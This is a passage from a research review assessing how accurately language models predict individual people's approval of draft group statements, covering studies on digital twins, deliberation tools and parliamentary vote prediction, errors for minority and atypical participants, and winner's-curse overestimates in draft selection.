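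Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which people often quote as "85% accuracy". The ratio reasonably allows for inconsistency, but it isn't the share of what could be predicted, because a model can match someone's answers more often than they match their own. For the earlier person who approves nine times in ten, a proxy that always predicts approval would have a ratio of 1.10.

The model reached a ratio of 0.71 when given only demographic data and 0.70 when given a short paragraph in which participants described themselves. Most of the score was therefore available without an interview, and using the interview closed about half of the gap between 0.71 and 1. The ratio was still 0.79 with a random 80% of each interview removed, so much of the benefit came from a fraction of the transcript.

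Digital-twin studies use long questionnaires instead of interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 US residents more than 500 questions over four sessions. Models built from these answers predicted held-out answers with about 72% accuracy, compared with about 82% for the participants' own repeated answers.

The follow-up, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. It ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, with members of the same panel and with their twins. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were models given only demographic data. The correlation between a twin's answers and its human counterpart's averaged only about 0.2, although detailed personal information improved it.

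Accuracy and correlation can differ this much because accuracy here depends on the distance between predicted and actual answers as a share of the scale. Suppose half of the participants answer 3 on a five-point scale and half answer 4. A model that predicts 3.5 for everyone is off by half a point out of a four-point range, so its accuracy is 87.5%, even though it can't tell any two participants apart. Correlation measures how well a model distinguishes between participants, which a proxy must do to predict who would object to a draft.

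One can translate a correlation into pairwise accuracy if both sets of numbers follow bell curves:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to ordering 56% of pairs of people correctly. Fish and colleagues' model ordered 83.3% of pairs correctly when comparing people's ratings of the same statement. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because real ratings come in steps and dropping tied pairs removes some of the hardest cases, but it is still very large.

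The profiles' relevance probably explains the difference better than their length does. The twins had answers to hundreds of questions, but the new studies often asked about something else. The much shorter abortion survey was entirely about abortion. The topic may also have helped, since many Americans have settled views on it. Fulay and colleagues' experiment falls between the two. Its predictions from 45-minute interviews had a correlation of 0.72 with people's positions on three policies, which corresponds to about 76% of pairs.

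This suggests asking participants a few questions about the matter to be decided before asking many about themselves. The finding in *Deliberative Machines* that reward models improved when reflective conversations had users think about the question at hand is consistent with this. Ratings of a few example statements are probably worth collecting too. Nobody has yet tested separately how much the free text, the ratings and the reasons for the ratings each help predict approval of a draft.

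### The results side by side

The table lists the main tests. The first five concern statements, comments or policies, and the last three concern something only similar.

| Test | Participants and profile | What the model predicted | Result | Reference point | Comparable with other rows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | UK participants, about a third excluded as inconsistent; one paragraph of opinion | Which of two statements a person rated higher | Beat all baselines | Length and word overlap | No |
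| Tessler and colleagues | UK participants; one paragraph of opinion | A person's ranking of statements | Beat prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro | Chance | No |
| Fish and colleagues | 100 US residents; survey on the topic and four other ratings | Rating of a statement from 0 to 6 | Mean error 0.93; 86.7% of pairs | 50% for a constant answer | Loosely with the next two |
| Boehmer and colleagues | 51 active Polis users; their own comments | Votes for and against comments | 84% of users; about 67% of single pairs by conversion | 50% for guessing | Loosely, and only after conversion |
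| Fulay and colleagues | About 90 US online workers; 45-minute interview | Support for a policy from 0 to 100 | Right side 82% of the time; correlation 0.72 | 50% for guessing | Loosely with Fish and colleagues |
| Personalized RewardBench | Users of chatbots | Which of two good replies a person prefers | About 76% for the best models | 50% for guessing | No |
| Park and colleagues | 1,052 US residents; two-hour interview | Answers to a general survey | 69% of answers | 81% self-consistency; ratio of 0.71 with demographics only | No |
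| Peng and colleagues | US panel; answers to more than 500 questions | Answers in 19 new studies | About 75% accuracy; correlation about 0.2 | Same accuracy with demographics only | No |

The fairest comparison for statement approval is between Fish and colleagues' 87.4% for pairs from the same person and the roughly 67% estimated from Boehmer and colleagues' data, both with GPT-4o. But Fish and colleagues' abortion survey gave the model much more information, and its five statements took clearly different positions. The Polis comments in Boehmer and colleagues' data, on improving a city, cover many subjects, and a user's own comments may not address most of them. Real drafts for a group statement probably fall between these two cases, because the profile would be on topic but the drafts would resemble each other more than the abortion statements did.

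That last difference could matter a lot. Fish and colleagues' model made most of its ordering errors on pairs rated one step apart. If participants like all the shortlisted drafts about equally, nearly every pair will be that close.

Prediction accuracy is also limited by how consistently people rate the same statement. Suppose a person's two ratings of a statement each equal the same stable opinion plus independent noise, and that the opinions and noise follow bell curves. The table shows how well the best possible proxy, which would know the stable opinion exactly, would order pairs of single ratings.

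| Correlation between a person's first and second ratings | Pairs the second ratings put in the same order as the first | Pairs a perfect proxy would order correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 90% |

A proxy that scored 78% would be perfect in the first case but could clearly improve in the third. Fish and colleagues and Boehmer and colleagues each compared their predictions with a single answer per statement, so their results don't show how much of the remaining error came from the model and how much from the participants. Bakker and colleagues had the repeated ratings needed to separate the two, but used them to filter participants.

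There is strong evidence that models can predict an individual's approval better than chance. The evidence that they can predict it very well when the profile is detailed and on topic is only moderately strong, because it comes mainly from one survey about abortion. There is little evidence on how much they outperform a good simple baseline at ranking similar drafts.

### A test that would settle the matter

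Most of these results come from older models, including Chinchilla from 2022 and GPT-4o from 2024. Newer models may well do better, but accuracy doesn't depend only on general ability. In the Habermas Machine tests, a small trained model beat a much larger prompted one. No model can infer a concern from a profile that contains no hint of it.

A decisive test would have every participant rate real drafts and would use current models to predict those ratings. For instance, 200 people could each write an opinion on a question their group has to settle. A system would write drafts from these opinions, and every participant would rate the same 20, chosen at random to include drafts that the predicting model would have discarded. A week later, each participant would rate five of them again. The researchers would record the model's predictions before anyone rated the drafts and wouldn't exclude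 anyone for inconsistent ratings.

They would then report the proxy's accuracy next to two baselines. One predicts each person's rating of a draft from the average rating other participants gave it, and the other from that person's average rating of other drafts. They could easily add the two together as a third baseline and report accuracy on crossed cases, where people disagree about which of two drafts is better. The repeated ratings would show how close the proxy came to the limit.

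The average of other people's ratings is a hard baseline to beat, because it uses real votes that a working system wouldn't have. Beating it would be good evidence that the proxy predicts individuals. A proxy that only matched it could still help shortlist popular drafts, but that result wouldn't justify treating the proxy's output as any particular person's vote.

If accuracy varied between people by around 15 percentage points, the standard error of the proxy's average accuracy across 200 participants would be about one point. Bakker and colleagues allowed about a minute per rating and paid £15 an hour. At those rates, 25 ratings and five minutes of writing would cost £7.50 per person, or about £1,500 for all 200.

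## Whether the errors fall on minority and atypical participants

A proxy that is right 85% of the time might make a few mistakes about everyone or most of its mistakes about the same few people. The second pattern is worse for a group seeking a statement most members can accept, because those few people would have less influence than the others on every statement.

### Three kinds of participant

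A participant holds a minority opinion if most other participants disagree with them on the question. A participant belongs to a minority social group if few others share their ethnicity, first language, disability or a similar trait. A participant is atypical if their answers differ from what their profile or group would suggest.

A model's accuracy across all participants often differs from its accuracy for those in the minority. Suppose 100 residents are writing a statement about closing a high street to cars, and 80 favour the closure.

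| Participant | Minority opinion | Minority social group | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car commuter who opposes the closure, as most car commuters do | Yes | No | No |
| One of three wheelchair users, who favours the closure | No | Yes | No |
| A member of a cycling club who opposes the closure because traffic would move to her street | Yes | No | Yes |

Whether a participant is atypical depends on what their profile includes. The third participant's opposition is hard to predict if her profile lists only her membership in a cycling club. It becomes easy to predict if the profile has a paragraph in which she complains about traffic on her street, even though she still holds a minority opinion.

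### Why a proxy might do worse for them

A proxy with incomplete information makes smaller errors overall if its predictions lean towards the average, but this makes them least accurate for the people furthest from the average. If the predictions are as accurate as the information allows and the ratings follow bell curves, someone whose rating is *d* points from the average gets a prediction that is, on average, only *r*²*d* points from it, where *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

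Suppose the average rating on a seven-point scale is 5 and *r* is 0.7, close to the 0.72 in Fulay and colleagues' experiment. People who would rate the statement 5 get an average prediction of 5. People who would rate it 1 get an average prediction of about 3, so their strong disagreement looks mild. This happens even if the model isn't prejudiced, and it mainly affects people with minority opinions.

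Minority social groups are more affected by a shortage of similar people in the training data. To train their reward model, Bakker and colleagues collected ratings from 1,524 people, which gave them 10,434 pairs. A group that made up 2% of those people would have had about 30 members, who would have supplied about 200 pairs spread over many questions. Some models, such as Zhang and colleagues', fill gaps in one user's data with the choices of similar users, so they have less to draw on when there are few similar users.

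When a profile contains little beyond demographic data, a model has to rely on what it associates with the participant's demographic group, which may be a stereotype. Even accurate associations can be weak. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) simulated selecting panels from 1,151 UK survey respondents. Panels that matched the whole pool on demographics, and even on party, reflected its range of concern about climate change no better than random samples. The study tested panels rather than predictions about individuals, but matching on those traits should have helped if they were strongly related to climate concern.

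Writing style can also mislead a model. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, had models predict how members of the European Parliament voted from their earlier speeches. GPT-4o sometimes took sarcasm literally. It also predicted a vote against a proposal because the speaker complained about slow progress, although the speech ended in support of it. People who write indirectly, or who criticise something they would accept, are easy to misread in the same way.

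Machine translation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% with speeches in their original languages to between 76% and 78%. If a consultation translates everyone's opinions into the majority's language before predicting their approval, its predictions might therefore be less accurate for people who speak another language.

### How an average hides the gap

Suppose a proxy predicts 90 of 100 participants correctly 92% of the time and the other ten 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

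(90 × 92% + 10 × 50%) / 100 = 87.8%

For a yes-or-no prediction, 50% is no better than a coin toss. Yet the overall figure is only 4.2 points lower than it would be if the proxy did equally well for everyone.

An update could raise overall accuracy while making the proxy less accurate for the ten. If accuracy rose to 94% for the 90 and fell to 40% for the ten, overall accuracy would rise to 88.6%.

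A single error can also change the group's choice. In the earlier example with five participants, the fifth rated statement A at 2 and statement B at 4. Suppose the proxy predicts that this person would rate A at 5, but predicts every other rating correctly.

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 6, 6, 6, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 |
| Predicted ratings | 6, 6, 6, 5, **5** | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 |
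| Real minimum | 2 | 4 |
| Predicted minimum | 5 | 4 |

Nine of the ten predictions are exactly right, and the mean error is 0.3 points, about a third of what Fish and colleagues measured in their abortion survey. But the one wrong prediction makes the minimum rule pick A, which the fifth participant rejects, instead of B.

Choosing by the highest mean would select A with or without the error. So the error causes harm under the rule meant to protect the least satisfied person, because that rule works only if the proxy detects that person's dissatisfaction.

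### Raters who depart from the consensus

*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides fairly direct evidence on whether unusual people are harder to predict. The study tested how well language models could predict an individual's judgments of chatbot replies. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of replies and could prefer either one or answer "neutral". There were two tasks, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator made 100 judgments per task.

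The profile contained one to eight of the annotator's own judgments. Some versions added the reasons the annotator gave aloud while looking back over the task, or a log of how they had used the interface, such as their clicks and the time they spent on each part. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, then predicted the annotator's other judgments.

Adding reasons to the profile improved predictions, while adding interface logs tended to make them worse. With judgments and reasons in the profile, the models correctly predicted 53.7% of helpfulness judgments and 50.5% of harmlessness judgments on average, compared with 49.6% and 45.2% without any profile. Examples from a different annotator helped far less, so much of the gain came from information about the individual.

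Accuracy varied widely between annotators, from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. Predictions were less accurate for annotators who departed from the consensus on that task more often (correlation −0.68). With only 21 annotators, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.35 to −0.86, but it is fairly clearly negative.

Between 20% and 23% of judgments departed from the consensus. A predictor that always gives the consensus answer is wrong about all of these by definition, whereas the personalised models got about 36% of them right. This is a small achievement, since random guessing among three answers would get 33%. If the models were right about 36% of these judgments and about 54% of all helpfulness judgments, they must have been right about roughly 58% of the judgments that agreed with the consensus. (This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures may come from different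 versions of the test.)

The models also failed to beat a baseline that always predicts each annotator's most common answer. It would be useless for choosing a statement, because it predicts the same response to every draft. But it shows how much of a proxy's accuracy may come from knowing how a person usually answers.

The link between disagreement and low accuracy has two other possible explanations. Some of the hardest people to predict may have had weak preferences rather than unusual ones. Annotators who often answered "neutral" were especially hard to predict (a correlation of −0.89 on helpfulness), and answering "neutral" when others have a preference is also a departure from the consensus. Careless annotators would also often disagree with the consensus and be hard to predict. Having people judge some pairs twice would help identify them.

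The study only moderately supports the worry about minority opinions. It concerns ratings of model outputs, and someone with unusual standards for chatbot replies doesn't necessarily have unusual political opinions. The profiles also contained no demographic data, so the results don't show how well the models would predict people from minority social groups.

### Minority opinions in summaries

Research on summaries also provides indirect evidence. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarise people's written opinions on ten public questions, then measured how well each summary represented each contributor.

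The measurements came from an automated judge, a small language model trained on ratings from thousands of people. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how that person would rate the summary. Its four scores include one for how well the summary reflects the person's perspective and one for whether they would approve of policymakers using it. Because these scores are predictions rather than people's actual ratings, the judge's errors could be mistaken for failures of the summaries.

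Two of the questions were about tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each and identified minorities in two ways, by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and by using software to find the 10% of texts least like the others with the same stance or theme. The table shows how much lower the judge scored the summaries for these people than for everyone else.

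| Minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their opinion was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose text was unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The scores run from 0 to 1, and one point on people's five-point rating scale corresponds to 0.125. The largest gap is therefore about two thirds of a rating point, and the others are between 0.16 and 0.32 points. Across all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036 for unusual texts and 0.001 for random sets of the same size. All 18 models showed a similar gap, so chance is not a good explanation.

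The gap could arise because the summaries neglect minority opinions, because the judge underestimates how well the summaries suit these people, or both:

measured gap = real gap + difference in the judge's average error

The comparison with random sets can't separate the two causes, because a judge that gave unfairly low scores to anyone with unusual wording would still score random sets alike. The judge's scores also have a correlation of only about 0.5 with real people's ratings, so they may contain considerable error.

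The judge's errors could make the gap look smaller than it is if its predictions lean towards the average, or larger if it relies on similarity between texts. For example, one respondent wrote about using AI to help ferment kombucha. A summary that mentioned hobbies might satisfy that person, but the judge could predict disapproval because the summary shares few words with what they wrote.

The researchers already have data that could help separate the causes. They kept 900 human judgments out of the judge's training, each with a written opinion from the same person. They could search those opinions for unusual texts in the same way and compare the judge's scores with the real ratings for each group.

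The two minorities hardly overlapped, so feeling that one is in the minority is evidently quite different from writing something unusual. If the published overlap of 1.8% for the tariff question is a share of all 1,000 respondents, 18 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

Neither is quite the same as holding a minority opinion. On tariffs, the software searched for unusual texts within each stance, so it would not flag someone who gave the usual arguments for an unpopular stance. This part of the study is therefore better evidence about atypical participants than about those with minority opinions.

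### Votes in the European Parliament

The European Parliament publishes how each member voted in roll-call votes, so researchers can compare predictions with real votes for each party. But members are public figures under pressure from their parties, and they vote on laws and resolutions, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well models predict whether ordinary people would approve a statement.

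*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) used language models to predict 27,770 votes by 710 members on 47 proposals. The most successful setup gave the model each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group, along with anonymised speeches from the debate. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, was most accurate for centre-left and liberal groups and least accurate for groups at either end of the political spectrum.

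The model predicted too many votes in favour and almost no abstentions. Without a politician to imitate, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. It therefore best predicted the members who tended to vote as it would have voted anyway. Errors in this direction are the more dangerous kind for a group trying to agree on a statement, because they count objections as approval.

When the researchers replaced the speeches with ones that argued the opposite, predictions changed much more for members at the political edges than for those in the centre and centre-left. Predictions for members at the edges evidently depended more on the wording of the prompt.

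Yang and colleagues gave the models more personal information, namely what each member had said in the debate. The table shows how often two of their models correctly predicted a vote for or against, without being told the member's party.

| Political group | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| The Left (far left) | 75% | 47% |
| Greens (left) | 66% | 61% |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 88% | 89% |
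| Renew (liberal) | 88% | 86% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 83% | 81% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 84% | 54% |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 86% | 60% |

The smaller model did badly on both the left and the right, but GPT-4o did badly only on the left. Its 22-point gap between the Greens and Renew is too large to be chance, with at least 140 test speeches from each group. Yang and colleagues observed that GPT-4o tended to predict approval when a speech mentioned climate policy or human rights, even if the speaker criticised the proposal. That may explain some of the errors on the Greens, who might vote against a climate law because they think it is too weak.

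Kreutner and colleagues' best model predicted the Greens well and the far right badly, whereas GPT-4o did the reverse in Yang and colleagues' test. The two studies used different models, votes and profiles, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference. Either way, organisers can't assume that two proxies will be inaccurate for the same groups.

Yang and colleagues kept each speech the same and changed the speaker's gender in the prompt. Calling every speaker female instead of male lowered accuracy by seven points for Mistral Large, four for Llama 3.2 and three for Claude 3.5, but by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4o. A gender label can therefore change some models' predictions even when the speaker's words stay the same. This test doesn't establish whether the models predicted real women less accurately than real men, because that would require comparing accuracy for the two groups.

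When GPT-4o guessed speakers' genders in a separate task, some of its mistakes followed stereotypes. It associated assertive, analytical speeches with men and environmental or social concerns with women. A proxy that made similar associations could make different predictions for two people with the same written opinion because their demographic data differed.

### Flattening and the members who break ranks

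Researchers also worry that models "flatten" identity groups by portraying their members as more alike than they are. This is a particular problem for atypical members. If 15 of 20 farmers in an assembly would oppose a statement and a model predicts that all 20 would, the model is 75% accurate for farmers but wrong about all five who would support the statement.

Kreutner and colleagues found mild flattening, with predicted votes varying about 15% to 20% less than real ones. Within parties, the median variation was 0.11 for predicted votes and 0.13 for real ones. Within the broader European groups, it was 0.08 for predicted votes and 0.10 for real ones.

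A model can predict the right amount of disagreement but attribute it to the wrong people. If five farmers support the statement and the model predicts support from five other farmers instead, the number of supporters is right but ten predictions are wrong. For the centre-left and liberal groups, Kreutner and colleagues' model usually got the group's majority position right, which suggests that most of its remaining errors were about members who voted against their own group. A profile based mainly on party affiliation can't identify these atypical participants.

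Adding the party to the prompt may improve predictions for a group overall but worsen them for some of its members. In Yang and colleagues' test, adding the party raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy for the European Conservatives and Reformists from 76% to 87%, but that figure alone doesn't show whether predictions improved for members who voted differently from most of the group.

### Evidence that dissenters can still benefit

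A proxy might predict dissenters less well than other people and still help them. Bakker and colleagues chose the statements with the highest predicted average agreement, and these also did better than all the alternatives when scored by the actual agreement of the person in each group who agreed least.

They then tested whether selecting for the least satisfied person would help that person more. Using the same drafting model and proxy, they chose statements by the mean, product or minimum of the scores (the product ranks statements in the same order as the geometric mean). Real participants rated the chosen statements. None of the rules had the expected advantage on its own measure. In the only comparison where the confidence interval excluded chance, statements chosen by the mean had higher minimum agreement than those chosen by the minimum.

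Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the mean already favours the least satisfied, so the rules tend to give similar results. Prediction errors could also make the results similar, since they affect a minimum more than a mean. Suppose five people would really rate two drafts as follows, and the proxy gets one rating wrong.

| | Draft P | Draft Q |
|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 |
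| Predicted ratings | 5, 5, 5, 5, **2** | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 |
| Predicted mean | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Predicted minimum | 2 | 3 |

Everyone, including the fifth person, prefers P. Selecting the statement with the highest predicted mean correctly gives P, but selecting the one with the highest predicted minimum gives Q. With an inaccurate proxy, a rule meant to protect dissenters can leave them worse off than using the mean would.

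This is decent evidence against assuming that the minimum rule protects minorities in practice, but weaker evidence that proxies treat minorities well. Bakker and colleagues measured the lowest rating in each group without tracking particular kinds of people. They also acknowledge that their participants, all from the UK, were not very diverse and may have agreed with each other unusually often. The result could differ in a group with a lasting minority whose views the proxy predicts wrongly every time.

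Tessler and colleagues examined how much weight the Habermas Machine's statements gave to minority opinions. They used software to convert each opinion and statement into numbers that represent its meaning, and placed each text on a line between agreement and disagreement with the question's proposal. People's positions on this line had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions they stated themselves. The researchers then modelled each group's statement as a weighted average:

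statement's position = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position

If *w*, the minority's weight in the statement, were zero, the statement would take the majority's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and *w* was also 0.29 in the initial statements. It rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after participants wrote critiques. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the initial statement would be at +0.42 and the revised one at +0.28, somewhat closer to the minority.

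This is good evidence that the machine's statements didn't generally ignore people who were outnumbered. But it is about the text of the statements, not the accuracy of the predicted rankings. The average weight could also be 0.29 if the minority had no influence in some groups and a great deal in others. The increase to 0.36 followed real critiques, so it shows the value of asking people as much as the quality of the predictions.

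The method also reduces each opinion to a single position. In the high street example, the cyclist and the car commuter would be at about the same point on the line, because both oppose the closure. A statement that addressed parking but not traffic on side streets might give "the minority" its fair weight while leaving out the cyclist's objection.

### What an adequate audit would report

An audit should report the proxy's accuracy and the direction of its errors separately for each relevant group. Overestimating a group's approval hides its objections, while underestimating it may rule out statements that its members would have accepted.

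The audit should cover all three kinds of participant:

- For minority social groups, it can compare groups that the organisers choose in advance. It can also change only the demographic details in a profile, as Yang and colleagues did with gender, and count how many predictions change.
- For minority opinions, it can plot error against each person's distance from the majority, measured as the average gap between their ratings and the typical rating of the same statements.
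- For atypical participants, it can first predict everyone's answers from their group or demographic data alone, then check how the full proxy does for the people whom that simple prediction got most wrong.

The second and third comparisons can make an accurate proxy look biased. Suppose someone's stable opinion of a statement is a 4, but on a given day they might rate it 3, 4 or 5. A perfect proxy predicts 4. If the auditors look only at low ratings, they will include this person only when the answer was 3, and wrongly conclude that the proxy overestimates dissenters' ratings. The auditors should therefore use one set of answers to decide who is unusual and a different set to measure the errors, and report each group's self-consistency.

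Small samples are the main practical obstacle. The table shows how many independent predictions per group an audit would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap in accuracy between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Accuracy in the two groups | Predictions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 85% and 65% | 73 |
| 85% and 75% | 250 |
| 85% and 80% | 905 |

Several predictions about the same person provide less information than the same number about different people, because a proxy that is wrong about someone once is likely to be wrong about them again. If the correlation between errors about the same person is 0.1, 20 ratings from one participant provide about as much information as seven independent ones. Detecting a ten-point gap would then take about 37 people in each group.

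By this standard, the existing tests of statement approval are too small. Fish and colleagues' test had 100 participants with five predictions each, so a group that made up a tenth of the sample would have ten people and 50 predictions. Even a large gap in accuracy could easily go unnoticed. Few consultations have enough participants from every small group, so organisers would have to combine results from several consultations or recruit extra people from those groups for the audit.

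## Whether accuracy holds for the statements the model helps to select

A proxy can pass an audit on test statements for every group of participants and still overestimate approval of the statement it selects. Researchers pick test statements without looking at the proxy's scores, but the selected statement is the draft with the highest score. A draft can score highest because participants would like it best or because the proxy overestimated its approval the most. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the "winner's curse", after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

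### Sixteen equally good drafts

Suppose a group would give each of 16 drafts a mean rating of 4.5. The proxy's prediction of each mean has an independent random error that follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The largest of 16 such errors is on average 1.77 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.9 points. The proxy would therefore predict a rating of about 5.4 for the draft it ranks highest, overestimating its true rating by about 0.9 points. A test on randomly chosen drafts would find no overestimate on average.

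An error of 0.5 is realistic for a small group. Fish and colleagues measured an average error of 0.93 for single ratings, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2. Averaging over five people with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to about 0.5. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of drafts, from 0.5 points with four drafts to 1.3 with 100 and 1.6 with 1,000.

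Real drafts aren't equally good, which makes the overestimate smaller. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the general case for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best test score. Their result carries over to drafts. Write *s* for the standard deviation of true approval between drafts, *e* for that of the errors, and *κ* for the expected highest of the draws (1.77 for 16 drafts). Then, on average,

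overestimate of the winner = *κe*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

winner's true advantage over the average draft = *κs*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

Only errors that differ between drafts count towards *e*, because an equal error on every draft leaves their order unchanged. In the table, the total error stays at 0.5 while the other quantities vary.

| True spread between drafts (*s*) | Correlation between errors on different drafts | Winner's true advantage | Overestimate due to selection |
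|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Drafts that one model writes from the same set of opinions tend to be similar, so their true approval levels differ little, which increases the overestimate. The prediction errors for these drafts are probably similar too, and that reduces it.

Correlation between the proxy's errors for different participants makes the overestimate of the winning draft's rating larger. With 100 participants and independent errors, the error in the predicted mean shrinks to 0.12 points and the overestimate to 0.2. But if the errors in predicting different people's ratings of the same draft have a correlation of just 0.2, the error in the mean stays at about 0.5 and the overestimate at 0.9, however many people take part. Some correlation is likely because one model makes all the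 predictions.

### When the overestimate does harm

An overestimated winner can still be the right choice. In the table's first row, the group loses nothing because all the drafts are equally good, and in the rows where the drafts' true quality varies, the winner is better than average. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selection bias in randomised experiments, similarly points out that someone who only wants to pick the best option needs to identify it but not to know how good it is. This also supports using proxies for shortlists.

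The harm comes when organisers rely on the predicted score itself, for instance by announcing that the group's mean approval is 5.4 or by adopting any draft predicted to score above 5. A draft whose true approval is 4.5 would pass that threshold about one time in six, and in those cases its predicted score would be about 0.8 points too high on average.

When drafts are selected for predicted unanimity, the model's overall accuracy on them can look reassuring even if most have an objector it missed. Suppose a model predicts each person's yes or no correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. Suppose also that, in a group of five, one draft in ten would win everyone's approval and the rest would each meet one objection. Of the drafts for which the model predicts five approvals, 61% have an objector. Yet 88% of the individual predictions about these drafts are correct, slightly more than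 for drafts in general, and all the errors are missed objections.

Random errors have a standard remedy, which is to pull each score towards the average. With *s* and *e* both at 0.5, half of the winner's predicted advantage is real, so halving the advantage gives the right answer on average. In one of Hu and Tang's checks, the measured advantage of the selected instructions was 5.0 percentage points too high when the selection test had 16 items. Shrinking it by an estimate of this kind brought it within 0.6 points of the real figure. (Their tasks were classifying questions and solving maths problems, so the amounts don't carry over to approval ratings.)

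A proxy may already avoid overestimating the winning draft's score by itself. Fish and colleagues' proxy returns an expected rating, and if the probabilities behind it were right, the winner's score would not be too high on average. Their published check grouped predictions by the participants' real ratings and found that the averages roughly matched. Selection needs the reverse check, which groups drafts by predicted rating and tests whether, for example, those with a predicted rating of 5 also have an average real rating of 5. A proxy that adds random noise to the true rating would pass the published check but fail this one.

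### A bias towards generic text

Shrinking the scores doesn't help if the proxy overestimates a particular kind of draft. Boehmer and colleagues added their penalty for missing details because of one such bias, in favour of short, generic statements. This kind of bias can determine which draft wins when the proxy picks from many. Suppose the proxy scores 16 equally good drafts with random errors that have a standard deviation of half a point, and also overestimates the four generic ones by half a point. A generic draft then wins about two times in three, compared with one time in four without the bias.

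Their correction has the model give two scores from 1 to 6. Agreement measures how far the participant would agree with the statement, and specificity measures how many of the details in the participant's own text appear in it. The predicted approval is

agreement − *c* × (6 − specificity) / 5

where *c* sets the largest possible penalty (one point in their experiments). Here are two invented drafts for someone who wrote about potholes in Elm Street and a dangerous walk to school.

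| Draft | Agreement | Specificity | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city should look after its roads. | 5.6 | 1.5 | 5.6 − 0.9 = 4.7 |
| Repair Elm Street first and add a crossing by the school. | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.3 − 0.3 = 5.0 |

The generic draft scores higher on agreement alone, but the specific draft scores higher after the correction, in which one point of specificity makes up for 0.2 points of agreement.

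The correction is sensible, but Boehmer and colleagues didn't calibrate it against real ratings. They describe *c* as a setting that controls how detailed the slate should be. People may also really agree more with generic statements, because there is less in them to object to. In that case the formula replaces the aim of predicting agreement with a different one, that a statement should represent someone in detail. Both aims are legitimate, but only real ratings of generic and detailed drafts could show whether, and by how much, the models overrate the generic ones. The existing accuracy tests provide little evidence on this. In Fish and colleagues' test, for example, all five statements were three sentences long and took distinct positions, so a bias towards short or vague text was unlikely to show up.

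Even with the correction, Boehmer and colleagues' system selected some statements that said very little. In one slate of 14 statements, drawn from reviews of a contraceptive pill, two differed only in whether the side effects "settle down" or "subside", and another was the single word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues attribute the repetition partly to the process, which adds short statements aimed at small groups early, and partly to the short profiles, many of which made only a few points.

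### Why held-out accuracy isn't enough

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how badly a bias of this sort can mislead. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities, where an algorithm predicts each person's chance of finding work in each city and picks the placements with the highest predictions. They built the simulation so that no placement could do better than a random one. The usual method of evaluation, which estimates the benefit with a predictive model, still reported gains of around 60%. (Real schemes may work nonetheless. After seeing the critique, one team established gains with a method that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes.)

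They also prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate on held-out data and well calibrated, and even if a second model, trained on separate data, does the evaluation. A bias may be tiny across the test data but large in the unusual cases that an optimiser selects. If two models of the same type share the bias, evaluating with the second won't reveal it.

The parallel with proxies is close but not exact. A placement algorithm makes a separate choice for every person, so it has thousands of chances to favor an option because of a prediction error, while a system that picks one of 16 drafts makes a single choice. Fish and colleagues' process is in between because it uses predictions to select both the statements and the people each one represents, and errors can inflate the scores at both steps.

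### Simulated groups that agree too often

Another possible shared error is predicting more agreement than a group would reach. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 online discussions with a DeepSeek model in place of each participant. The discussions were about the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated participant started from the answer its human counterpart had given before the discussion. Shao then compared how often the simulated and human groups ended with all members giving the same answer.

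| Groups compared | Human groups in full consensus | Excess in simulated groups, chat mode | Excess in simulated groups, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 groups in which everyone posted | 51% | 34.1 points | 44.4 points |
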